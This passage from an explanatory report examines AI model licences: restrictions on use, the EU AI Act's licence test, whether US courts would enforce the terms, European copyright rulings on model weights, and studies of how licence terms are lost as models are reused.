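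Evidence from military use of AI is mixed on whether use restrictions work. Researchers linked to China's army ignored Meta's ban on military use, as Stallman would have predicted. But the US Defense Department fought to remove two purely contractual limits from Anthropic's policy, so even a powerful state may take such terms seriously.

Stallman objects on moral grounds to developers having any power to restrict how people use their software. He compares a licence with use restrictions to a pen sold with conditions on what its owner may write. People might use the pen to order a dissident's torture, but he thinks its maker has no right to control what they write. He would also oppose a ban on military use, because he condemns wars of aggression but not self-defence.

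One reply is that a model contributes more directly to the harm than a pen does. A fraudster with a pen must invent the lie himself, while a model can invent it, translate it and adapt it to each victim. The developer may also know about weaknesses that users can't see. Licensors base restrictions partly on a model's known capabilities and limitations, according to an account of OpenRAIL published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

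Stallman does allow developers to influence use by choosing which functions to build. This is reasonable advice for a text editor but hard to apply to a general-purpose model. OSI itself stresses that models acquire abilities in training, often unpredictably, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3's hacking skills. A developer can exclude some material from the training data, but it cannot simply leave out the ability to help with fraud. The comparison with a pen is therefore weaker for models than for most software, although this doesn't show that a licence is the right remedy.

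Another reply is that people who give their work away may decline to assist some uses of it. McDuff and colleagues describe restrictions as an option for developers and don't want every licence to contain them. This argument is persuasive when one laboratory among many declines to help with surveillance. It is less persuasive when thousands of products depend on a few companies' models, because those companies' preferences then work rather like regulation. The pass-on clause also binds people who got the model from someone else to the original developer's restrictions.

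The last objection is that incompatible licences divide the shared stock of software and models into parts that people cannot combine. Standard clauses would help people combine one RAIL model with another, but they wouldn't help with the GPL, which forbids anyone to add restrictions when passing the software on. As several Slashdot commenters pointed out, the GPL has restrictions of its own, but nobody has to accept the GPL to run a program. Its restrictions apply when someone distributes the software, and they exist to give recipients the same freedoms.

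The two camps disagree less about the name. McDuff and colleagues call it "obvious" that use restrictions contradict the four freedoms, and one suggestion from the OSI panel was to call such models "responsible source". With a separate name, users would know that they need to read the restrictions, and whether restrictions are a good idea could remain an open question.

### A ban on fraud and a ban on medical advice

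The strength of these arguments depends on the restriction. A clause that forbids only fraud creates almost no uncertainty, since users must avoid fraud anyway, and legislators have already made the moral judgement. Stallman calls such a clause superfluous wherever fraud is a crime. It may still give the developer a claim of its own, but a fraudster willing to risk prison will probably not worry about a licence. Even so, the clause makes the licence incompatible with the GPL and takes the model outside OSI's definition.

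The general BigScience licence goes further and forbids breaking any applicable laws, including unjust ones. A journalist who used BLOOM to edit an article criticising the government, in a country that bans such criticism, would breach the licence as well as the law, even if BLOOM's developers approved of the article. OSI's distinction between warning users about laws and incorporating those laws into the licence avoids this, because a warning does not affect the journalist's permission to use the model.

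The same licence bans medical advice, which is often lawful. Suppose a charity wants to fine-tune BLOOM to answer questions about fever in a region with few doctors. The RAIL camp has a good argument here, because a language model can invent a dose and the charity may not notice. The charity is also likely to obey the licence, so the ban would probably stop the project. But the developers don't know whether patients would otherwise see a doctor or get no help at all, and a ban written in 2022 also covers much better derivatives made later. Banning only medical advice given without human review would partly meet this objection.

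Use restrictions that repeat existing law are easier to justify but add little protection. Those that go further can prevent careless harm by people who respect licences, but they can also stop those people from doing something useful.

### What the EU exempts open-source models from

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is roughly one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their own products. A developer that uploads such a model to Hugging Face places it on the EU market and becomes its "provider", with duties that began to apply in August 2025. Article 53(2), which the law firm Slaughter and May quotes, exempts providers from some of these duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

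| Duty | Ordinary model | Qualifying open-source model | Model with systemic risk, under any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
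| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is based on the assumption that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. Publishing weights reveals little about the training data or copyright, so the duties on those subjects remain. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and above that level an open-source licence does not exempt it.

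Most people who fine-tune a model have no provider duties. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that they become providers only if their modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24 operations, far more than a hobbyist could run. The licence test therefore matters mainly to original developers.

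### The Commission's licence test

The Commission published these guidelines on 18 July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains. To qualify as open source, a licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Slaughter and May point out that a licence lacking any one of these rights does not qualify.

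Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify for the exemption if it limits a model to research or non-commercial use, forbids distribution, requires extra permission above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Charging for the model also rules out the exemption, even if academics can use it for free and only businesses pay. A developer may verify users' identities for security, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

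The Commission's guidelines are harder to apply to restrictions on use. One paragraph allows only those that ensure attribution or sharing under comparable terms. A later paragraph also accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The Commission could therefore accept some restrictions that OSI would reject.

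A model under Apache 2.0 passes the EU AI Act's licence test. It also qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption if its developer publishes the required information and doesn't charge for the model, and if the model stays below the systemic-risk threshold. The developer doesn't have to release training code or the detailed data information that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires, so a model like Mixtral can count as open source under EU law while failing the OSI's definition.

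It is uncertain whether an OpenRAIL model would qualify for the exemption. In the general BigScience licence, the ban on exploiting minors looks like an acceptable safety term. The ban on all medical advice concerns public safety, but a regulator might find it disproportionate because it also covers advice that a doctor has checked. The ban on breaking any law is hardly "specific". BigScience also reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, which fits poorly with the Commission's view that a provider should not use its intellectual property to restrict use. One unacceptable term could lose the model the exemption. BigCode's version has a better chance of qualifying because it has no right of remote restriction. A shorter RAIL limited to a few serious dangers would also have a better chance.

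Llama 2's licence clearly does not qualify as open source because of its threshold of 700 million monthly users, even though few companies are large enough to reach it. Z.ai could argue that the security review in GLM-5.3's licence is a safety term, but the review applies only to very large hosting companies, and the Commission might conclude that it unfairly targets Z.ai's competitors. If GLM-5.3 counts as a model with systemic risk, Z.ai has the same duties whether or not the licence qualifies as open source.

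### What the exemption encourages

The exemption gives developers of smaller models a reason to drop commercial conditions and keep only narrow safety restrictions, if any. It saves a large company little, since the company probably writes technical documentation anyway, but a university outside the EU might be glad to avoid paying for a representative. It is uncertain which safety terms the Commission will accept, so a cautious lawyer will tend to recommend Apache 2.0, even though it gives the developer no claim against people who misuse the model.

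Public bodies differ on whether licences should restrict use. McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers highly open models whose licences do not allow unethical use. A developer who adopts a broad RAIL might therefore meet PEReN's preference but lose the EU exemption.

The licence does not affect these duties for models above the systemic-risk level, so the exemption gives their developers no reason to choose one licence over another. Google's and Meta's move to Apache 2.0 fits the incentive for smaller models, but competition from permissively licensed Chinese models may explain it just as well.

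A developer outside the EU can also avoid the duties with a licence that clearly excludes use and distribution in the EU. If another company still builds the model into a product sold there, the guidelines treat that company as the provider. Such a licence could not count as open source, because it denies access to people in particular countries.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties apply to systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and are separate from the duties on general-purpose models. A company that builds a recruitment tool on an Apache 2.0 model therefore has more time to comply, but the licence test for the model itself has not changed.

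## Whether the terms can be enforced in law

The EU's licence test depends on what a licence permits and forbids, whether or not a court would enforce those terms. In the United States, there is a strong argument that courts often would not. The most detailed version is in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Mark Lemley, who teaches law at Stanford. They argue that developers probably own no copyright in their models' weights, which leaves very little to license, and that contract law and other claims only partly make up for this.

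Their article begins with the question of whether someone who supplies a thing without owning it can control how others use it. The publisher of a dictionary, for example, cannot stop a reader from using a word she learned there.

Suppose a developer publishes a model under an OpenRAIL licence that forbids spreading false information in order to harm people. A marketing company downloads the model from the developer's page and uses it to write fake bad reviews of a client's competitors. A second company finds a copy of the model on another site, with the licence file missing, and does the same. The developer wants to stop both.

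### Copyright in the weights

Copyright gives the author of an original work the sole right to copy, adapt and distribute it. The right holds against everyone, including people who have never dealt with the author. A copyright licence is permission to do what the right would otherwise forbid. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, neither marketing company needed permission to copy them.

American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office explained in 2023 that a person must have had "creative control" over a work made with AI. It compared a prompt to the instructions a customer gives an artist. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the software determines the rhymes and the words. Henderson and Lemley think that training a model is similar, because developers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the model's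 billions of numbers. The human-author rule looks secure for now, because the Supreme Court declined in March 2026 to hear a challenge to it (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*).

The second problem is that weights are functional, and the US Copyright Act does not protect procedures, systems or methods of operation. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) traces this rule to an 1879 Supreme Court case, which held that the copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not cover the system itself. McCabe, who spent 20 years negotiating technology contracts for large companies, agrees that the rule excludes weights from copyright.

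Copyright protects ordinary software, which is also functional, even as ones and zeros that only a computer can read. This is an obvious objection to the argument that weights fall outside copyright because they are functional. Henderson and Lemley reply that those ones and zeros are a translation of something programmers wrote, whereas weights do not translate anything a person wrote. This is a good reply, but it assumes that developers are not authors of their weights. If a court decided that they are, the argument about function would be much less secure on its own.

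A developer could instead claim that the weights are a compilation of its training data. The United States protects a compilation only if somebody selected or arranged its contents creatively, and in 1991 the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory. Most developers gather text from the internet automatically and own little of it. A developer that wrote some of its own training data might argue that the model memorised this text, so copying the weights also copies the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any large developer would say this in court, because authors and publishers are suing AI companies, arguing that models store their works.

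The developer's best copyright claim is to the code it supplies for running the weights. Programmers wrote that code, so copyright probably protects it. But many other programs can run the same weights, so users don't need the developer's code.

No court appears to have decided whether a developer owns copyright in weights, so Henderson and Lemley's conclusion is still a prediction.

### Conditions, covenants and *Jacobsen v. Katzer*

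Ownership matters so much because open-source licences rely on copyright. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that wrote free software for model railways. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of its files into a commercial product without the authors' names and other notices that the licence required. The trial court treated these requirements as promises, which meant Katzer might have broken a contract but had not infringed copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court disagreed and held that the requirements were conditions enforceable under copyright law.

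A condition limits the owner's permission. Someone who copies a work without meeting the condition has no permission and infringes copyright, so the owner can seek an injunction (a court order to stop), even against a person who never agreed to the licence. A covenant is a promise made by someone who has permission. If that person breaks it, the owner has only a contract claim against them, normally for the owner's financial loss. People who give their work away can rarely show such a loss, so the decision in *Jacobsen* was very important to open-source authors.

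The power to withdraw permission to copy is much less useful to AI developers if Henderson and Lemley are right that anybody is free to copy the weights.

Use restrictions might not count as licence conditions even if copyright protected model weights. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. The case concerned a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, which the game's terms forbade. The court treated this ban as a covenant rather than a condition, because playing a game automatically does not in itself infringe copyright.

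A ban on harmful falsehoods looks similar, because the marketing company copies the weights as an honest user does and the harm comes from what it writes with them. A pass-on clause is more likely to be a condition, since it applies when someone distributes the model, and copyright covers distribution. BigCode made compliance with its whole licence a condition of the copyright grant, but a court that followed *MDY* might still treat the use restrictions as promises.

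### Whether the user agreed to the terms

A contract can restrict the use of something that nobody owns, so a developer can bring a contract claim without proving copyright. The developer must first show that the user agreed to the terms, but American courts do not require much proof of this. An appeals court recently distinguished three kinds of online agreement.

| Kind of agreement | How the user meets the terms | Example | Does it bind the user? |
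|---|---|---|---|
| Clickwrap | Has to accept them before going on | Meta's official download page for Llama | Yes |
| Sign-in-wrap | Sees a notice near a button that continuing means accepting | ChatGPT's start page | Sometimes |
| Browsewrap | Could find them somewhere on the site | Probably a licence file in a folder that anyone can download | No |

If the first marketing company clicked to accept the licence, it has a contract with the developer. If the developer published the weights without an access gate, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, the company could argue that it never agreed to anything. That argument would be harder to make if the company's lawyers had read the licence file before the company used the model.

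The second company has a much better defence. A contract binds only the people who make it, and this company got the file from a stranger with no terms attached. Henderson and Lemley observe that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. American courts have sometimes enforced restrictions on an object or piece of software against its later owners. But they generally dislike such restrictions, which would be especially hard to justify for something in which nobody has property rights.

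A pass-on clause solves this problem only if everyone obeys it. If someone shares the model without the terms, the people who get it from them have not agreed to anything. The developer may have a claim against that person, if it can identify them and show that they had agreed to the clause. But a claim against an individual may not be worth much, and it does not stop the second marketing company.

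### Whether copyright law displaces the contract

In the United States, contract law is state law, and federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. This is a problem for model licences because a contract that restricts copying of uncopyrightable material can work rather like a private copyright.

One form of preemption is in the Copyright Act itself, which displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright. It can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, as long as the material belongs to the general kinds of work that copyright covers. Otherwise states could restore protection that Congress deliberately withheld. A state-law claim survives if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim about copying. Courts disagree on whether a user's promise counts as such an element.

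In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database of telephone listings. It reasoned that a contract affects only the people who make it, while copyright affects everybody. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), however, an appeals court in New York refused to enforce the terms of Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius had accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of those terms, but it did not own the lyrics, and the court decided that its contract claim was in substance a copyright claim.

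The other form, conflict preemption, applies when a state-law claim would get in the way of a federal law's purposes. In 2024 Judge William Alsup relied on it to dismiss claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. The posts belonged to users, not to X, and Alsup wrote that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system". He accepted that state laws with a different purpose, such as protecting privacy, could still apply.

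How open a licence term is to legal challenge depends on what it restricts. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training rival models to be the hardest to enforce, because these bans control copying and adaptation and also limit competition. They consider the bans hypocritical too, since AI developers argue in their own defence that training on other people's work is fair use. A developer that relied on copyright to enforce such a ban could also face a defence of copyright misuse, which an appeals court upheld in 1990 against a software licence that forbade customers to develop competing products for 99 years.

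Research-only terms have middling prospects of being enforced. Courts often treat a promise to pay as an extra element, and a research-only licence resembles a demand that businesses pay. Bans on deception, malware or impersonation have the best prospects because they serve purposes other than controlling copying. The developer in the example could argue that it objects to fake reviews regardless of how the marketing company obtained the model. Judge Alsup's reasoning could still weaken such terms if courts applied it broadly.

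Henderson and Lemley add that developers have more commercial reason to sue over rival products than over harm to strangers. Developers may therefore be least likely to go to court over the terms they have the best chance of enforcing.

McCabe, who writes about contracts for hosted AI, takes a more moderate position. He notes that two other appeals courts have split over software contracts that forbid reverse engineering, meaning taking a product apart to learn how it works. He wants judges to look harder at contracts that recreate intellectual property rights, without striking them all down. He would have judges ask whether the customer could see and value what it was giving up, and whether a restriction in effect creates a new property right. A clear ban on harmful falsehoods would probably do well on both questions, because users can understand it when they accept it and remain free to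 use the weights in almost any other way.

### Anti-circumvention, computer misuse and torts

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. Published weights have no such lock, because the developer has released the whole file. A developer could argue that a model's trained refusals are a lock, but it would need to identify a copyrighted work that they protect. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that getting around a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention under the DMCA.

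The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. For years, many courts allowed website owners to use it against visitors who broke their terms of service. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who had permission to use a database did not exceed his access by searching it for an improper purpose. Some scholars argue that removing a model's refusals gives a user unauthorised access to what the refusals blocked. Henderson and Lemley call this argument a stretch when the user lawfully holds the entire model.

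Trespass to chattels is a tort, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. It covers interference with somebody's belongings, and website owners have used it against companies that collect data from their servers. California's highest court requires actual harm to the property, such as damage to the computer. A court allowed X to continue with a claim of this kind after X alleged that Bright Data's scraping had caused server failures. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine does not use the developer's servers after the download.

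Claims of unfair competition or unjust enrichment are open to the same preemption argument as contract claims if they are really about copying. Weights that anyone can download cannot be trade secrets, because they are not secret. Weights shared only with approved researchers, such as the first LLaMA models, might qualify if each recipient had promised to keep them confidential. The developer might then have a claim against the person who leaked them, but trade secret protection would not last long once the file was public.

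### What developers have tried

After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies, including one to GitHub dated 20 March. Under the DMCA, a copyright owner can notify a website that it is hosting infringing material, and the site normally removes the material to protect itself from liability. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice, after which the owner usually has to sue to keep it offline. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

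Meta had little besides takedown notices to use against people who had downloaded the leaked copies, because they had never accepted its terms. The notices depended on Meta owning copyright in what those people had copied, and Meta never had to prove that it did. The episode shows that websites may remove a model on request, but not whether a court would have agreed with Meta.

Developers have also passed up fairly clear opportunities to enforce their terms in court. People have used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, although its licence forbids harassing others. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over this or any other breach of a responsible-use term. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered such images, but on behalf of the public and under California law. Developers of hosted models have mostly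 just closed accounts. In January 2024, for instance, OpenAI banned the maker of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

Litigation is expensive, but Henderson and Lemley think large AI companies have a stronger reason to avoid it. Websites increasingly publish terms that forbid AI companies from training on their content. A developer that won a case over its own terms might help those websites enforce theirs, and if it lost, other users would see that its licence was weak. Some enforcement probably happens in private, since Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms.

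No court appears to have ruled on a model licence's use restrictions by early December 2026. The nearest case concerns a legal database that its publisher, Fastcase, licensed to Alexi, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) explains that the two disagreed about whether the licence let Alexi use the database for its generative AI product. Fastcase terminated the licence and sued for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets, among other things. In December 2025 Alexi asked the court to restore the arrangement while the case continued. A ruling could show how judges read a restriction on AI use. But Fastcase and Alexi dealt with each other directly, so the ruling would not help much against somebody who found a model on a file-sharing site.

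Two disputes in March 2026 involved open-weight models more directly, but they were about credit and notices, not harmful use. According to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, the coding company Cursor released a feature based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 without naming the model. The Japanese company Rakuten deleted the MIT licence file from the code of a product it had built on DeepSeek V3. A requirement to keep a copyright notice closely resembles the terms in *Jacobsen*, so a claim over deleted notices would be fairly strong for the code. A claim over the weights would raise the usual question of ownership.

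### The case that some terms would hold

Henderson and Lemley may underestimate how much human choice goes into a model. The case the Supreme Court declined to hear concerned a picture for which the applicant claimed no human contribution. Developers select data, decide how to mix it, write examples for fine-tuning and sometimes edit particular behaviours directly. A court could find enough creativity in some of this to protect part of a model, especially a small one trained on examples its developers wrote. But choosing what a model is trained on does not necessarily make someone the author of the numbers that training produces. The argument seems weakest for the largest models, whose data is mostly collected automatically.

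The contract argument is stronger. Henderson and Lemley concede that courts may well enforce some terms against users who agreed to them, particularly in places that follow *ProCD*. A developer that makes people click to accept a short, specific list of prohibited uses would have a reasonable case against the first marketing company. It might ask for an injunction, which would avoid having to calculate its losses. This suggests an access gate can have some legal value even if anyone who clicks through it gets the weights.

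A licence can also influence companies even if nobody goes to court. A company may comply to avoid paying for a long dispute, even one it would probably win. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to contracts that the law would not enforce. This influence works mainly on organisations with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and it may also discourage useful safety research.

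A policy argument also supports enforcement. Private contracts can forbid hate speech and disinformation, including some that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, prevents American legislators from banning. Henderson and Lemley see the appeal of this argument but would leave most decisions about harmful uses to legislators, who answer to the public.

Legislators can also back a licence term with a statute. California's AI Transparency Act requires some developers to make their licensees preserve a system's ability to put hidden labels in its output. A developer that learns of a breach has 96 hours to revoke the licence. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much if the licence is unenforceable. But the Act also orders a licensee to stop using the system after the developer revokes the licence, and that duty does not depend on copyright because it comes from the statute.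 It is less clear whether the duty covers someone who got a copy elsewhere and never accepted a licence.

The position may also be different outside the United States. This kind of preemption arises from the relation between US federal and state law, so a court in England or Germany would not have to ask whether a federal copyright statute displaced the contract. It would still need to find an agreement, and it might reject an unfair standard term. British law also has a rule for computer-generated works, which treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. The EU protects some databases in which the maker has invested heavily, even if the contents were not creatively selected. It is uncertain whether weights would qualify under either rule, and Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who see similar problems with copyright in weights under Canadian and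 EU law.

### What European courts have found inside weights

Courts in England and Germany have begun to rule on whether a model's weights contain other people's copyrighted works, but they have not had to decide whether the developer owns the model.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the picture agency Getty sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, for using its photographs. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty withdrew a central part of its claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers dealing in infringing copies that someone else has made. Adde (2026) explains that Getty argued Stability had imported and distributed such a copy by making the model available in the UK.

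The High Court rejected this claim on 4 November 2025. It accepted that something intangible can be an "article" under the law on infringing copies, as Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*. It also accepted that training on infringing copies had altered the weights. But according to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), the court found that the weights reflected patterns and features learned in training and had never stored the pictures, so the model was not an infringing copy. Getty won on some trade mark claims about Stable Diffusion's output.

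In December 2025 a High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty argues that the term can cover an article even if it contains no actual copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. The outcome matters to anyone who distributes open weights in the UK, because Getty's argument is about the model file itself, regardless of what a user does with it.

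A court in Munich reached a different result a week after the High Court's judgment. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that GEMA claimed GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word. The court agreed that storing the lyrics in the model was a reproduction under German law. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* adds that the exception for text and data mining, which allows some automated analysis of copyrighted works, did not apply because the models kept the lyrics permanently.

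The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the two rulings as a direct contradiction over weights. The courts' descriptions of a model do conflict, but the difference may be partly due to the evidence. The English court found that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's pictures, while the German court had evidence that ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics. A model may memorise a famous song but keep only general patterns from an ordinary photograph.

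GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* reports that the court treated works memorised in a model on German servers as infringing copies. The court also ruled on the training, which took place in the United States, although only collecting societies such as GEMA can bring such a claim before it. According to Pinsent Masons, the court applied American law to the training and German law to the operation of the service.

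These cases affect a developer's own claim to its weights only indirectly. The English reasoning makes it harder to argue that weights contain a copy of the developer's training data. The German reasoning would help a developer that had trained its model to memorise a text it owned, since anyone who copied the weights would copy that text too. But songwriters and publishers could use the same argument against the developer if the model had also memorised their work.

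### Why a licence cannot settle claims over training data

A licence can only grant rights that the licensor holds. If a model contains lyrics that a songwriter owns, the developer cannot authorise anyone to copy them, whether the model's licence is Apache 2.0, MIT or a RAIL. A company may therefore follow every term of the licence and still infringe someone else's copyright. The usual "as is" disclaimer makes it hard for the company to recover its losses from the developer.

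Under the Munich court's reasoning, a German business that downloads a model with memorised lyrics might make a new infringing copy by saving the weights on its server. It is harder to predict who would be responsible for the model's output. The Decoder reports that the court held OpenAI responsible, rather than its users, because OpenAI ran the models, chose the training data and controlled what the models memorised. With an open-weight model, the developer chooses the data but another company may run the service, so a court would have to decide whether choosing the data or running the model matters more.

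Mills reports that Anthropic settled a case about pirated books for $1.5 billion after a judge found that it had stored more than 7 million of them. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Ross made a search tool, so the decision does not settle whether training general-purpose models infringes copyright. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested in November that Google could be liable when its Gemini models reproduce news articles, though the court does not have to follow this advice.

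A developer can reduce the risk to its users by training on material it owns or has licensed for this purpose, or by promising to cover their losses. Both cost money, and a promise to cover losses is especially risky for a developer that gives its model away and does not know how many people use it.

### Each claim against a direct downloader and a later recipient

The ratings below apply Henderson and Lemley's analysis of US law to published weights. A direct downloader is someone who got the model from the developer, and a later recipient is someone who got a copy from somebody else without accepting any terms.

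| Claim | What the developer must show | Direct downloader | Later recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the weights | Human authorship of something more than a functional system, and breach of a condition connected with copying | Weak | Weak, but no agreement is needed |
| Copyright in the accompanying code | Copying of the code outside the licence | Fairly strong if the user kept the code and broke a condition | The same |
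| Contract, for a use restriction | Agreement, a breach, a suitable remedy, and no preemption | Moderate after a click to accept, weak without one | Very weak |
| Contract, for a ban on training rival models | The same, and no conflict with competition policy | Weak in most courts | Very weak |
| Anti-circumvention | Bypassing of a technical lock on a copyrighted work | Very weak | Very weak |
| Computer misuse | Access to a computer without permission | Very weak | Very weak |
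| Trespass to chattels | Harm to the developer's own computers | None if the model runs elsewhere | None if the model runs elsewhere |
| Unfair competition or unjust enrichment | A wrong that goes beyond copying | Weak | Weak |
| Trade secrets | Secrecy, and improper acquisition or disclosure | None for public weights, possible for a leak of restricted ones | Very weak once copies have spread |

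## Finding breaches and obtaining redress

A legal claim is useful only to someone who knows that a breach has happened and whom to pursue. Getting redress for harm that someone caused with an open model takes five steps:

1. noticing the harm
2. tracing the model behind it
3. identifying the licence term, policy or law that the use broke
4. finding a person or company that has to answer for it
5. obtaining a remedy, such as an order to stop, the removal of an image or compensation

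If each of the five steps succeeded in four cases out of five, independently of the others, only about a third of cases would end in a remedy (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The actual chances depend on the type of harm. Someone who sees a fake nude picture of herself knows at once that something is wrong, while a job applicant rejected by a biased model may never find out. The developer may know the least, because it receives no record of how people use downloaded copies.

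### How licence terms disappear

A use restriction helps with the third step only if people can still find it. Licence drift is the loss or replacement of licence terms as people copy a model, alter it and build it into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced this drift from training data to finished applications. They collected licence details for about 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". To exclude programs that only mention a model in a comment, they analysed the code's structure and looked for about 11,000 known ways of loading or running a model. This left about 136,000 projects that used 6,999 of the models. They used a scanner to read the licences in each project and a rule-based checker to compare them with the model's licence.

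The checker found a conflict in 35.5% of the links between a model and an application. In about 97% of these conflicts, the model's licence was restrictive and the application's was permissive. Applications were least likely to keep AI-specific licences, such as RAILs.

| Model's licence | Links where the application had the same type of licence |
|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% |
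| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Share-alike (a weaker form of copyleft) | 1.7% |
| AI-specific | 0.4% |

The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on Jewitt and colleagues' assumption that AI-specific licences require an application to reproduce the restrictions of any model it uses. When they instead applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were written for conventional software, the rate fell to 3.2%. Their assumption is right for an application that includes the weights, and under the BigScience licence it is also right for one that gives customers hosted access. But many projects on GitHub probably contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face. The user then gets the model from its original page, and the project's MIT licence covers only the project's own code. Such a project may mislead its users without breaching anything, so 35.5% is a better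 estimate of how often a project's licence omits a model's restrictions than of how often people break them.

For 86.4% of the conflicts, the checker could suggest at least one licence that would have satisfied the model's terms, so most conflicts came from a poor choice of licence, which a willing developer could correct in minutes. The others needed a different model, because no licence for the application could satisfy the terms of all its parts. Users could learn about the restrictions from a corrected licence file, but they could still ignore them.

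### Missing notices and forbidden uses

Studies of licence compliance mostly measure whether licence files are missing, rather than whether people follow the rules in them. A company can delete a licence file without harming anyone, and a fraudster who keeps the file can still break every rule in it.

| | Missing notice | Forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| Example | An application omits the MIT licence of its model | A website makes sexual images of real people |
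| How to find it | Compare the files | Learn what people did with the model |
| Who loses | The developer, who gets no credit, and users, who cannot see the terms | The people in the images |
| Repair | Restore the notice | Stop the service, remove the images, compensate the people |

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) audited models and datasets labelled with the permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. These licences require anyone who shares the work to keep the licence text and copyright notices. Of 4,077 models, 4.2% contained the full licence text and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among the 15 verified organisations with the most followers on Hugging Face, only 7 of 462 models and datasets had both, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub. GitHub projects conventionally include a licence file, while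 developers on Hugging Face usually just name the licence in the model card, and the site displays it as a label.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that people who reuse these models may fall outside the licence, because they cannot pass on a text they never received. This risk seems small if the developer chose the label, since a company that marks its own model "MIT" would struggle to persuade a court that it had not given permission. The missing text matters more when a stranger uploaded a copy, because the label may be wrong and users have nothing to check it against. Supplying the documents also does little good if the next developer drops them. Even among models that had both, only 5.75% of links to applications preserved the copyright notice.

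Because the three licences allow any use, the audit provides no evidence about misuse. Misuse is also much harder to detect automatically. McDuff and colleagues note that code scanners can find a program that uses a model under a RAIL but may not reveal how people use the program. The code of a portrait editor looks much the same whether customers retouch their own photographs or make fake nude images of their colleagues.

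### How far researchers can follow a restriction

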